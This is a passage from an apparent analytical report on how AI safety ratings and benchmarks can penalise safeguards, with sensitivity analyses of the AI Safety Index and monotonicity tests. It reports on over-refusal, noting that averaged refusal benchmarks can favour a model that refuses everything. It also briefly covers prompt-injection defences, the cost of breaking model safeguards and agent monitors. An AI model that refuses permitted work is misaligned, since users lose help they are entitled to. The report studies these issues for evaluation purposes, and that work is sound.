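It follows that we shouldn't add safeguards that let a system grow more powerful before it fails. The argument doesn't apply to other safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

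Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. One comes from optimists, who reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires a precision that causing damage does not. Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and later lapses will do more harm.

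Others would focus on mitigation, which means limiting the damage once a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation but think it faces the same obstacles and could also delay failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber go higher, could also slow her fall if she grabbed them. Her expected injuries could then be milder even though she falls from higher up.

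A third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that safeguards should be judged by total harm rather than by the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly, but 2,000 fewer people die in total. Judging actions by the size of the first disaster would therefore rank saving the village below doing nothing, which is the kind of reversal this report looks for in ratings. Cappelen and colleagues agree that saving the village is right, but they doubt that AI disasters would be this independent. For example, AI that seems safe may attract more money, which would bring a final catastrophe sooner.

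### If failure isn't certain

A small calculation shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of failing each year, and a first failure in year t does t units of harm, because the system keeps getting more capable. A safeguard halves the yearly chance to 5%. If p is the yearly chance and the danger lasts n years, the expected harm from the first failure is the sum of t × p × (1 − p)^(t−1) over t from 1 to n.

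| How long the danger lasts | Expected harm without the safeguard | Expected harm with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 years | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 25 years | 7.49 | 7.52 |
| Forever | 10 | 20 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain with or without the safeguard, which only delays it from year 10 to year 20 on average and doubles the harm. If the danger ends after ten years, perhaps because researchers have found a reliable way to control such systems, the safeguard prevents many failures altogether and cuts the expected harm by a third. With these invented numbers, the safeguard is worth having if the danger lasts no more than 24 years.

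People can also act to end the danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI safety: a climb to armageddon?* objected that the climbing example is a poor fit for the central safety measure under discussion, a pause or halt. The third premise doesn't hold for a pause, because a pause stops the climb.

The third premise fits OpenAI's risk levels better, because they let OpenAI deploy a more capable model once it has safeguards. To account for this, a rater needs evidence that a company trained or released a more dangerous model because it had the safeguard. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) similarly recommends that researchers report any gain in general capabilities alongside the gain in safety, to show that total risk fell.

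A related argument is that preventing small accidents removes warnings that might persuade people to ban dangerous AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely in the hope of a ban, and point out that the warnings may never come. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who proposed using accidents in this way, reply that they support making the most of accidents that happen, but not causing or allowing them. Their proposal therefore gives raters no reason to mark a company down for preventing an accident.

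### Feeling protected

Risk compensation means taking more risk because you feel protected. The travel company's staff did this when they stopped checking payments because they relied on the filter. The ratio from *Defenses at Odds* can measure this effect too. The filter alone would have prevented 6 attacks in a hundred, but the staff let through 10 more by not checking, so the ratio is 10/6, or about 1.7. A ratio above 1 means the safeguard has increased the risk.

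*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports a real case from the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2021, experimenters in Paris, with and without masks, asked pedestrians for directions from one metre away while an observer recorded how close each pedestrian came. Over more than 4,500 interactions, people stood an average of 1 to 4 centimetres closer to masked experimenters. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 participants, people came 12% to 18% closer to masked characters. Participants who thought the mask made no difference to their risk didn't come detectably closer.

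The researchers then asked whether standing closer could cancel the mask's protection. They assumed that people already stood unusually close, that they moved another 15 centimetres closer, and that the mask only halved the risk at any given distance. Even under these unfavourable assumptions, the masked encounter was safer, so the ratio stayed below 1.

This result is limited because the researchers had to assume how quickly infection risk falls with distance, and they studied only one behaviour, in short conversations. People might also go out more. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after mask mandates, but couldn't tell whether infections rose or fell as a result.

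The wider evidence is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers would cancel out the benefit of safer cars by driving more intensively. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, later research showed his results to be wrong. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, compared car models across 2.6 million cars in Israel. They found more speeding tickets for models with driver-assistance systems, but only where drivers were already prone to violations. This finding is a correlation, and it concerns speeding tickets rather than crashes.

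None of these studies concerns AI, but one review suggests when people might compensate for a safeguard by taking less care. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises the review as saying that compensation depends on whether people notice the safeguard, how much difference they think it makes, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and whether they are free to do so. Staff who supervise an agent could easily meet all four conditions, because they know about the filter, trust it, find checking tedious, and decide how carefully to check. A rater therefore has good reason to ask whether human checks continued after a company added an automatic one, but shouldn't assume that they stopped.

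### Safeguards that help only in combination

Some partial safeguards neither reduce nor increase risk by themselves. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of an agent's dangerous actions, but nobody is on duty to stop them, so none are prevented. If the company then hires someone who stops 90% of the actions the monitor detects, the two together prevent 72% (0.80 × 0.90). If the company had hired the person first, without a monitor to alert them, that step would have prevented nothing, and the whole reduction would have appeared to come from adding the monitor. A rating based on current risk should not change after the first step, whichever it is, although a rating of preparation could reasonably give it some credit.

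The effect of one rule can also depend on another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a general-purpose AI developer and the specialists who adapt its technology. In the model, setting suitable safety standards for both produces more safety and better performance than regulating only one or neither. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a rater who looks only at developers could misjudge what their safeguards achieve.

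Improving one safeguard can also achieve nothing if attackers go around it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past the safeguards of four leading models. The highest cost was more than a hundred times the lowest. FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least secure capable model that attackers can access.

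If two equally capable models cost $100 and $10,000 to break, doubling the cost of breaking the stronger one leaves the cheapest attack at $100. An attacker who can switch freely between them is no worse off, and a score based on the lower of the two costs would correctly stay the same. Raising the weaker model's cost to $200 would help more, although it adds only $100 rather than $10,000.

The stronger model's rating should still rise, because attackers can't always switch to the weaker one, the two models may not be equally capable, and the improvement will matter more once someone fixes the weaker model. FAR.AI cautions that its figures measure how hard attacks are to find with its own tools, and that withstanding those attacks doesn't certify a model as secure.

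### Telling the cases apart

When a company adds a safeguard and its rating falls or stays the same, evaluators first need to establish what happened to the risk. This requires running the same tests on the system just before and just after the change, with attackers free to adapt and the usual staff in place. Evaluators also need to measure other risks, since the privacy defence on the Gemma model would have looked like a complete success on a privacy test alone.

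| Verdict | Evidence it needs | What a safety rating should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk rose | More expected harm with the safeguard than without it, by more than chance would explain, and repeated trials that point the same way | Fall |
| The risk did not change | Measurements precise enough to rule out any difference large enough to matter | Stay the same |
| The risk fell and the rating is at fault | Less expected harm, and a recalculation showing that the safeguard itself lowered the rating or earned nothing | Rise |

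Evaluators can easily conclude too soon that a safeguard makes no difference, because a small test may not detect its effect. Suppose an agent falls for 20 of 100 attacks without a safeguard and 17 of 100 with it. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 11 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 14 fewer successful attacks per hundred to eight more. If each test had 10,000 attacks and the percentages stayed the same, the margin would shrink to about one point, and the improvement would be clear.

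Before concluding that the rating is at fault, an outsider also has to rule out other reasons it changed, such as a new review panel or a different model. The simplest way is to recalculate the rating with only the safeguard changed. The conclusion also applies only to a rating that claims to measure safety, not overall value.

Whether a safeguard increases risk can depend on a value judgment, even when the measurements are clear. With both defences, the Gemma model leaked far less private information and gave somewhat more harmful answers. Whether its total risk rose depends on how bad each kind of harm is, so a rater must weigh the two against each other to give the model a single safety score.

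## Sensitivity analysis of safety ratings

Two careful raters could weigh leaked data against harmful answers differently. They could also disagree about the scale, the formula, the list of indicators and the choice of reviewers. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the safety rating varies when all these choices vary. Sensitivity analysis then measures how much each choice contributes to that variation.

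### Rebuilding an index many times

In the OECD handbook's procedure for composite indicators, the analyst lists every choice that could reasonably have been made differently, along with the alternatives and a probability for each. A computer then draws one alternative per choice at random, rebuilds the index and records each country's rank. After many repetitions, the analyst reports each country's median rank and a range, usually from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The choices have to vary at the same time, because some matter only in combination.

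The handbook tries this on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators such as patents and internet access. The analysts scored 23 countries while varying the scale, the formula, the method of setting weights, which of 20 experts supplied the weights, and whether to leave out an indicator. The average country moved almost three places from its official rank. With equal weights, South Korea came fifth under an arithmetic mean and sixteenth under a geometric one. The handbook says the index isn't a robust measure of technological achievement if experts really disagree this much about how to build it. Ranks were much steadier when the analysts always used a weighted average and varied only the other choices.

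For an AI safety scorecard, the analyst might vary the weights, the points for each letter grade and the type of mean. The analyst might also drop each indicator in turn and redraw the panel from a pool of reviewers. Each alternative should be one that somebody would defend, because absurd weights can make any ranking look fragile. Testing only weights very close to the original can make almost any ranking look solid.

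### First-order and total indices

Let Y be the result of interest, such as a company's rank, and let Xᵢ be one of the choices. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) ÷ V(Y)

where E is an average and V a variance. To calculate it, fix the choice at one alternative and average the rank over everything else. Do the same for each alternative, then divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of the rank. The answer is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on that choice.

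The total index also counts the choice's interactions with the others:

Tᵢ = E(V(Y | X₋ᵢ)) ÷ V(Y)

Here X₋ᵢ means every choice except the i-th. The total index is based on how much the rank still varies when all of those other choices are fixed, averaged over all the ways of fixing them. If the choices are independent, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, and the gap between them is due to interactions. A choice with a total index of zero can be made in any way without affecting the rank.

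For the Technology Achievement Index, the handbook applies both to the average shift in countries' ranks:

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Scale | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.50, so half of the variance comes from interactions between choices. The weighting method contributes little variance on its own but considerably more through its interactions with other choices.

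### Re-ranking the AI Safety Index

Outsiders can do only part of a sensitivity analysis of the AI Safety Index, which averages a panel's grades over reviewers and then over domains. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody else can recalculate the ratings with a different selection of reviewers. The Summer 2026 edition also gives the domain grades only as letters. The calculations below are new and use the letters' published values, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The unrounded scores could give different results. Even before any change to the method, the letter values put Alibaba Cloud fifth and Z.ai sixth, the reverse of the official order.

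The analysis covers 28 versions of the index (7 × 2 × 2), all using an arithmetic mean. Each version includes all six domains or leaves one out, weights the domains equally or in proportion to their number of indicators, and gives the letter grades either the Institute's values or equally spaced ones, which remove the large jump from F to D-.

| Company | Official rank | Ranks in the 28 versions |
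| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 (tied) to 7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 5 to 6 |
| xAI | 7 | 5 or 7 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral | 9 | 8 (tied) to 9 |

Leaving out Current Harms is the only choice that changes xAI's rank, raising it from seventh to fifth. xAI has an F in that domain, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have a C-. With equal weights and the Institute's letter values, xAI gets 2.7 points from the other five domains, Alibaba Cloud 2.4 and Z.ai 1.7. A reader interested only in catastrophic risk might defend leaving the domain out, since it covers matters such as watermarking and user privacy.

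The published overall scores allow a rough check on the rounding. Multiplied by six, they give 3.90 points for xAI, 5.28 for Z.ai and 5.22 for Alibaba Cloud. A C- appears to cover scores from 1.7 to just under 2.0, so without Current Harms Z.ai would have 3.3 to 3.6 points and Alibaba Cloud 3.2 to 3.5. xAI would have 3.9 minus its own Current Harms score, which is unpublished but must be below 0.7 because the grade was an F. xAI is clearly fifth if that score is under about 0.3. The score was 0.57 in Winter 2025, before the reports about Grok's misuse, so xAI's move to fifth is plausible but not certain.

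A geometric mean changes the results much more. With all six domains weighted equally, Anthropic scores 2.45, OpenAI 2.05 and Google DeepMind 1.87. The other six companies score 0 because each has an F in Existential Safety. But an F can represent an unrounded score above 0, so this formula needs unrounded scores. If Meta's unrounded Existential Safety score were still 0.33, as it was in Winter 2025, its geometric mean would be 0.98 instead of 0.

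xAI's rank also makes a small worked example of the two indices. Take the seven ways of including domains and the two means, with equal weights and the Institute's letter values. Tied companies share the average of the places they occupy.

| Domain left out | xAI's rank, arithmetic mean | xAI's rank, geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current Harms | 5 | 6.5 |
| Existential Safety | 7 | 7 |
| None, or any of the other four | 7 | 6.5 |

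If all 14 combinations are equally likely, the variance of xAI's rank is 0.265. The company's average rank is 6.71 with the arithmetic mean and 6.57 with the geometric mean. The variance of those two averages is 0.005, so the formula's first-order index is 0.005 ÷ 0.265 = 0.02. The index for the choice of domains is 0.140 ÷ 0.265 = 0.53. The remaining 0.45 comes from interaction between the two choices, so the total indices are 0.47 for the formula and 0.98 for the domains. The formula hardly changes xAI's average rank, but it determines whether leaving out Current Harms helps the company.

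### Pairs that keep their order under any weights

Sampling can only cover the weights that the analyst thought to include. Dominance covers all positive weights at once. Going by the letters, one company dominates the other in 31 of the 36 pairs, so their order is fixed. These are the other five, with the weight on Current Harms that would reverse each pair if the remaining domains counted equally:

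| Ahead with equal weights | Behind | Current Harms weight that reverses them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Z.ai | Above 44% |
| Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Above 39% |
| xAI | DeepSeek | Above 36% |
| Z.ai | xAI | Below 11% |
| Alibaba Cloud | xAI | Below 3% |

The current weight is 16.7%, so Z.ai's lead over xAI is the easiest to overturn.

Equal letter grades can hide differences in score. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads that domain. So Anthropic doesn't dominate OpenAI, and a rater who gave risk assessment enough weight could rank OpenAI above Anthropic. OpenAI's lead there can be at most about 0.4 points. With a lead that large, Anthropic would be ahead by about 2.7 points in total over the other five domains, or 0.54 per domain, and risk assessment would need around 57% of the weight to reverse the ranking.

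In 18 pairs, one company has a higher letter grade than the other in all six domains. These pairs match Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with each of the other six companies. Their order holds for any positive weights, any selection of domains, any scale that gives more points to a better grade, and all three kinds of mean. The ranking of the top three above the rest is therefore the most robust result in the table, at least for the grades this panel gave. The order within each group depends on weights or on decimals that the Institute hasn't published.

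### A weight is not the same as influence

People usually read a weight of 20% as meaning that an indicator accounts for a fifth of the result. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows why this is seldom true, using the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally when rating staff. If the three are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications explain 78% of the differences in the overall rating and the other two explain 1.6% each. The dean could rescale all three to have the same variance, but correlations can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each has almost three times the influence of publications.

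Their measure of influence is again the first-order index, applied to an indicator's score instead of a choice. It gives the share of the variance in the overall score that would disappear, on average, if that indicator were the same for everyone. When the relationship between the indicator and the overall score is linear, this share equals their squared correlation. Because the indicators are correlated with each other, the shares can add up to more than 1.

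Paruolo and colleagues applied it to six published indices. The last column shows the largest gap between the ratio of two weights and the ratio of their influences, with the most heavily weighted indicator as the reference. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of income's weight but 96% of its influence (0.81 ÷ 0.84), a gap of 0.63.

| Index | Some stated weights | Measured influence | Largest gap |
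| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Development Index 2009 | School enrolment 11%, income 33% | 0.81 and 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Human Development Index 2010 | Health, education and income 33% each | 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Times Higher Education university ranking 2008 | Staff-student ratio 20%, recruiters' opinions 10% | 0.21 and 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Shanghai university ranking 2008 | Alumni with Nobel or Fields prizes 10%, articles in *Nature* and *Science* 20% | 0.65 and 0.88 | 0.36 |
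| Index of African Governance | Five pillars at 20% each | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Resource use and "sustainable world" 29% each | About 0.65 and at most 0.10 | 0.91 |

(The paper's conclusions give slightly lower gaps for the 2010 Human Development Index and the Sustainable Society Index.)

Adjusting the weights can't always make each indicator's influence match its stated importance. The researchers calculated the weights needed for five of the six indices, leaving out the 2010 Human Development Index, which was already balanced. Only the Sustainable Society Index could be balanced with positive weights alone. Each of the other four would need at least one negative weight, which violates even weak monotonicity because a country that improved on that indicator would lose points.

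*Purely analytic composites* (2026) proposes another way to give each indicator its intended share of the variance, whatever the data look like. Any such correction has a drawback for a safety scorecard if it uses the spread among the rated companies, because adding a company would change the other companies' scores. The same thing happens when raters rescale to the best and worst company.

The table below gives the same measurements for the AI Safety Index, again calculated from the letter grades. Each of the six domains has a weight of 16.7%. The last column is an older measure, the covariance between a domain's contribution and the overall score, divided by the variance of the overall score. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the squared correlation because the older measure can be negative, but here its values are all positive and add up to 100%.

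| Domain | Squared correlation with overall score | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information Sharing | 0.98 | 18.5% |
| Governance & Accountability | 0.94 | 19.8% |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.92 | 17.5% |
| Existential Safety | 0.90 | 10.7% |
| Risk Assessment | 0.89 | 18.9% |
| Current Harms | 0.67 | 14.6% |

Nine companies are too few for precise estimates, but Current Harms clearly agrees least with the other domains, which is why it was the one that moved xAI. Existential Safety has a high correlation because only the top three companies scored above an F, but its share of the variance is small because the grades run only from F to D+. Leaving out Existential Safety did not change the order in any of the 28 versions.

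Although Existential Safety has little influence on the current ranking, going from an F to a C in it would add 2.0 ÷ 6 = 0.33 to a company's overall score, the same as in any other domain. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that a country or university could use the influence figures to decide what to improve first. That advice seems doubtful for a weighted average, unless improving one indicator tends to improve others.

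### When two safety tests reward opposite changes

Correlations cause a worse problem when they are negative. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in all. Item response theory comes from human testing and estimates an ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version they used, the chance that a model gives the safe answer to question j is

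P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

where θ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for common factors among the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance, so the benchmarks don't measure a single safety property. Three factors explained 77%, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They are confident that there are at least two factors but less sure of the third.

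Some safety benchmarks reward opposite changes in refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give credit for refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on them correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that do well on one kind of test tend to do badly on the other. Averaging the three scores can favor indiscriminate refusal. A model that refuses everything scores 100, 100 and 0, for an average of 66.7, while a model that refuses 30% of the harmful requests and answers every harmless one averages 53.3.

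Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three scores rise with strictness. To see whether this made the combined score more coherent, they checked how well 25 questions could reproduce the full score's ranking of models.

| Composite | Measure | Before reversal | After reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three refusal benchmarks | Average correlation between benchmarks | −0.18 | 0.78 |
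| Three refusal benchmarks | Rank correlation with full score, 25 questions chosen adaptively | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| All eight benchmarks | Rank correlation with full score, 25 questions chosen at random | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The reversal makes the score a much better measure of strictness but a worse rating of models. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones. Before the reversal, it averages 73.3, ahead of a model that refuses everything. Afterwards, it averages 66.7 (80, 80 and 40), while the model that refuses everything gets 100. If a developer reduces needless refusals and changes nothing else, the reversed score falls.

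An increase in any benchmark score does raise the raw average, but readers can't tell from the average whether a model became more discerning or just stricter. The researchers recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score. They also point out that an unweighted average gives extra weight to whatever several similar benchmarks measure. Five of these eight benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

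### An AI index that published its checks

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) rates how prepared 30 countries and the European Union are for the possibility of sentient AI systems. The index is a weighted average of six categories, and language models did the initial scoring under expert review. Rost tested the weights, the formula and the scoring.

The rankings barely changed when the weights did. With all six categories weighted equally, the rank correlation with the original was 0.995. Under an extreme scheme, with two categories at 30% each and the other four at 10%, the correlation was 0.957, although ten jurisdictions changed readiness level. Switching to a geometric mean gave a correlation of 0.982 and moved jurisdictions by about one place on average. Italy, which has very uneven scores, fell furthest, from 24th to 29th.

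Repeating the scoring made more difference. For the 15 jurisdictions scored at least three times, the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.4 points out of 100, while the United Kingdom leads the European Union by only 2.25 points. The Netherlands' score ranged from 30.4 to 50.3, which would move it from 19th place to first if every other score stayed as published. Rost therefore advises readers to trust the broad levels more than the ranks within them.

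The high correlations under different weights are little evidence that the chosen weights are sensible. All six categories tend to rise together, and a single underlying factor explains 70.7% of their variance, so almost any positive weights produce a similar ranking. Rost also reports the three checks separately, which can't show how the choices interact. Even so, these checks give readers more information about the reliability of the ranks than AI company scorecards do. Another country index, described in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), has a statistical annex that covers uncertainty analysis, sensitivity analysis and the effect of individual indicators.

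### A stable ranking can still penalise a safeguard

None of these methods tests for monotonicity. Suppose a rater averages over available items, skipping any safeguard that a company lacks. Company A has two safeguards with a strength of 80 and lacks a third. Company B has three at 60, and company C has three at 40. The companies rank A, B, C under any positive weights and all three kinds of mean, even if the rater leaves out one safeguard. A sensitivity analysis over those choices would show no change in any company's rank.

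Company A then builds the missing safeguard at a strength of 65. It still ranks first under all of those choices, but its score drops from 80 to 75. The analysis reveals no problem before or after, because every version tested skips missing safeguards. If the analyst had also tried counting a missing safeguard as 0, company A would have started at 53.3, behind B. That would have shown that the treatment of gaps matters, but not that building the safeguard lowers the company's score.

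A rating can be monotone but unstable. In AI Lab Watch's weighted average, for example, the order of Anthropic and Google DeepMind depended on the weights.

Sensitivity analysis changes the scoring rule but not the companies, so it can't test for monotonicity. That test requires improving one company's safeguards while keeping the rule fixed. The AI Safety Index's published letter grades can't be used for it, because a reviewer who marks a company down for a new safeguard does so before the grade is assigned. Even if every reviewer had made that mistake, the 18 secure pairs would stay in the same order under any weights.

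## Repairing a rating, and what the repairs cost

A rater who publishes a formula can test it for monotonicity with a short program:

1. Take one company's current scores.
2. Raise one indicator by one step and leave the others alone.
3. Recalculate the rating exactly as readers would see it.
4. Record whether it rose, stayed the same or fell, and by how much.
5. Repeat for every indicator and every company.

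The scorecard below is invented. The rater scores each safeguard 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, enters a dash if the company lacks that safeguard, and averages the remaining scores. An average of 80 earns an A, 65 a B, 50 a C and 35 a D.

| Company | Testing | Security | Monitoring | Incident reporting | Average | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 75 | 75 | 75 | – | 75.0 | B |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 37.5 | D |
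| Z | 50 | 25 | – | – | 37.5 | D |

There are 12 possible improvements, counting a move from a dash to 25 as one step. The test gives this output:

| Company | Improvement | New average | Change | New grade | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | Testing, security or monitoring | 83.3 | +8.3 | A | Rise |
| X | Starts incident reporting | 62.5 | −12.5 | C | Fall |
| Y | Any of the four | 43.8 | +6.3 | D | Flat |
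| Z | Testing or security | 50.0 | +12.5 | C | Rise |
| Z | Starts monitoring or incident reporting | 33.3 | −4.2 | F | Fall |

Five improvements raise the grade, four leave it unchanged and three lower it. Z also gains twice as much as Y for the same improvement in testing, only because Z's average leaves out two safeguards.

If the rater counts a missing safeguard as 0, the companies start at 56.3, 37.5 and 18.8, and each of the 12 improvements adds 6.25 points. Improvements no longer lower a score, but none changes a letter grade either, so readers see the gains only if the rater also publishes the numerical scores.

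For SaferAI's ratings, which cover 12 frameworks and 65 criteria, the test would take at most 780 recalculations, one for each criterion in each framework. If no rating fell, that would show only that no company can currently lose by improving one step on a single criterion. Showing that an improvement can never lower a rating, whatever the scores, requires a proof like the one for weighted averages.

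A panel of reviewers has no formula to recalculate, so its organisers could test whether adding a safeguard lowers a rating by writing two evidence sheets for an invented company, identical except for that safeguard, and giving each reviewer one at random. With only seven reviewers, this test would detect only large effects.

### Repairs and their side effects

| Fault | Repair | What it restores | Cost |
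| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rater skips missing items | Give a score range and rank by its low end | Strict monotonicity of the low end | Ranges overlap |
| Letters hide gains | Print unrounded scores beside them | Strict monotonicity of the published result | Tiny gaps look meaningful |
| Different reviewers grade each edition | Adjust for each reviewer's leniency | Weak monotonicity in the reviewers' grades | Loss of independence |
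| The method changes between editions | Use both methods in the year of the change | Comparisons with all else equal | Double the scoring |
| Weights cancel out in a product | Use them as exponents | Marginal rewards that depend on the weights | A zero still wipes out the score |
| An agent loses points for resisting attacks | Rank by attack success above a utility floor | Strict monotonicity in security, above the floor | A sudden drop at the floor |

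The score range applies only to items a company hasn't disclosed. If the company is known to lack a safeguard, that item scores 0. Suppose nobody knows whether company X reports incidents, so its overall score lies between 56.3 and 81.3. If X then discloses a weak reporting system that scores 25 on that item, the range narrows to a single value, 62.5. Ranking by the low end doesn't lower X's rating for disclosing, because the low end rises from 56.3 to 62.5. Ranking by the midpoint would, because the midpoint falls from 68.8 to 62.5.

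The White House scorecard by Wang and colleagues could also report scores as ranges. Suppose a company scores 53% and has disclosed nothing on the three indicators for the security of model weights. If all 30 indicators count equally, its range is 53% to 63%. Unlike a single score of 53%, the range shows how much of the shortfall might be due to nondisclosure.

The invented panel's average fell from 2.35 to 2.20 when its most lenient member left. Adjusting for reviewers would fix this. That member had graded 1.8 points above the others' average, so the adjustment adds a fourth grade of 4.0 (2.2 + 1.8) to the second edition, and the average rises to 2.65. The Future of Life Institute could do this without revealing any individual grades.

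But one company's grades are a poor guide to how lenient a reviewer is, so the Institute would want to use the reviewer's grades for all nine companies. A company's score would then depend partly on how its rivals did, which breaks the independence requirement. The adjustment also assumes that the departed reviewer was generous to everyone, although they may have known something good about that company.

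Scoring companies once under both the old and new methods would show how much of a trend comes from the change in method. In Summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute printed trend arrows for five companies, four of them pointing down, after adding two indicators and changing the panel. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, has a larger version of this problem. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, but only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the set of companies changed too. The researchers still conclude that transparency got worse.

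Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Scoring the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators would have shown how much of the rest was real, but it would have added a lot of work to an edition that already took the team a year. AI may reduce this work. For six companies, an AI agent found more information than the researchers on an average of 13 indicators per company and missed something on eight, although people still had to check what it found.

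A utility floor changes the rankings of agents considerably. In the AgentDojo results for GPT-4.1 that Hempel and colleagues reported, the undefended agent ranked second on Net Resilient Performance, behind Kairos and ahead of CaMeL and the PI detector. If agents must reach 35% utility and are then ranked by lowest attack success, CaMeL comes first at 0.2%, followed by Kairos at 2.7%, the PI detector at 9.5% and the undefended agent at 47.0%.

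A utility floor of 40% excludes CaMeL, which scores 38.0%, but keeps the PI detector, which scores 40.1% and leaks much more. Utility above the floor doesn't improve the rating. Reporting utility and leakage separately avoids these problems, but it doesn't rank CaMeL against Kairos, because each is better on one of the two measures.

### A score with a monotonicity proof

Many benchmarks for agent safety use a language model to judge, from a record of what an agent did and a written safety policy, whether the agent acted safely. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether these verdicts depend on the policy's wording. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without changing its meaning, flipped as many as 9.1% of one judge's verdicts beyond its usual randomness, so a safety score can change even when the agent's behavior stays the same.

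Their Policy Invariance Score rates judges on this:

max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4Δ + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U))

- Δ is how much more often verdicts flip after a rewording that keeps the meaning than when the judge reads the same text again.
- R is the share of flips that go from unsafe to safe when a lenient policy replaces a strict one. It should be 1.
- U is the share of all flips that happen in clear-cut cases under rewordings that keep the meaning.

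DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Δ of 3.5%, an R of 1 and a U of 43%, which gives a score of 1 − 5 × (0.014 + 0.129), or about 0.28. GPT-5.4-mini scored highest, at 0.70. Gemini-3-Flash gave unreadable answers in 153 of 735 comparisons, so Weng and colleagues published a range for it, from 0.03 if every unreadable answer counts as a flip to 0.41 if those answers are left out.

They also prove that the score always lies between 0 and 1, never rises when one of its three parts gets worse, and equals 1 only for a judge that is perfect on all three. Such proofs are rare for safety ratings. The proof is short. The weights are positive, so a worse part makes the deduction larger, and replacing negative results with zero can't reverse the order of two scores.

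The cut-off creates a flat region. If a judge is perfect on the other two parts, its score stays at 0 as U falls from 100% to 67%. None of the tested judges scored 0, partly because the researchers chose the multiplier of 5 to put the worst result just above 0. They call the score strictly monotone in the main text, but the theorem in their appendix covers only scores above the cut-off.

They also say nobody can game the score by trading one principle against another. That doesn't follow from the theorem, because the deduction is a weighted sum. A judge can let Δ get three points worse and make up for it by improving U by four.

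U has a more serious problem. It is a share of all flips, so it rises when a judge eliminates its more excusable ones. In an invented example, researchers test a judge on 100 clear and 100 ambiguous cases, with three same-meaning rewordings of each. The judge flips 5% of the time when it rereads an unchanged policy, and R is 1.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips in clear cases, same meaning | 30 | 30 |
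| Flips in ambiguous cases, same meaning | 40 | 10 |
| Flips under rewordings that shift the meaning | 30 | 30 |
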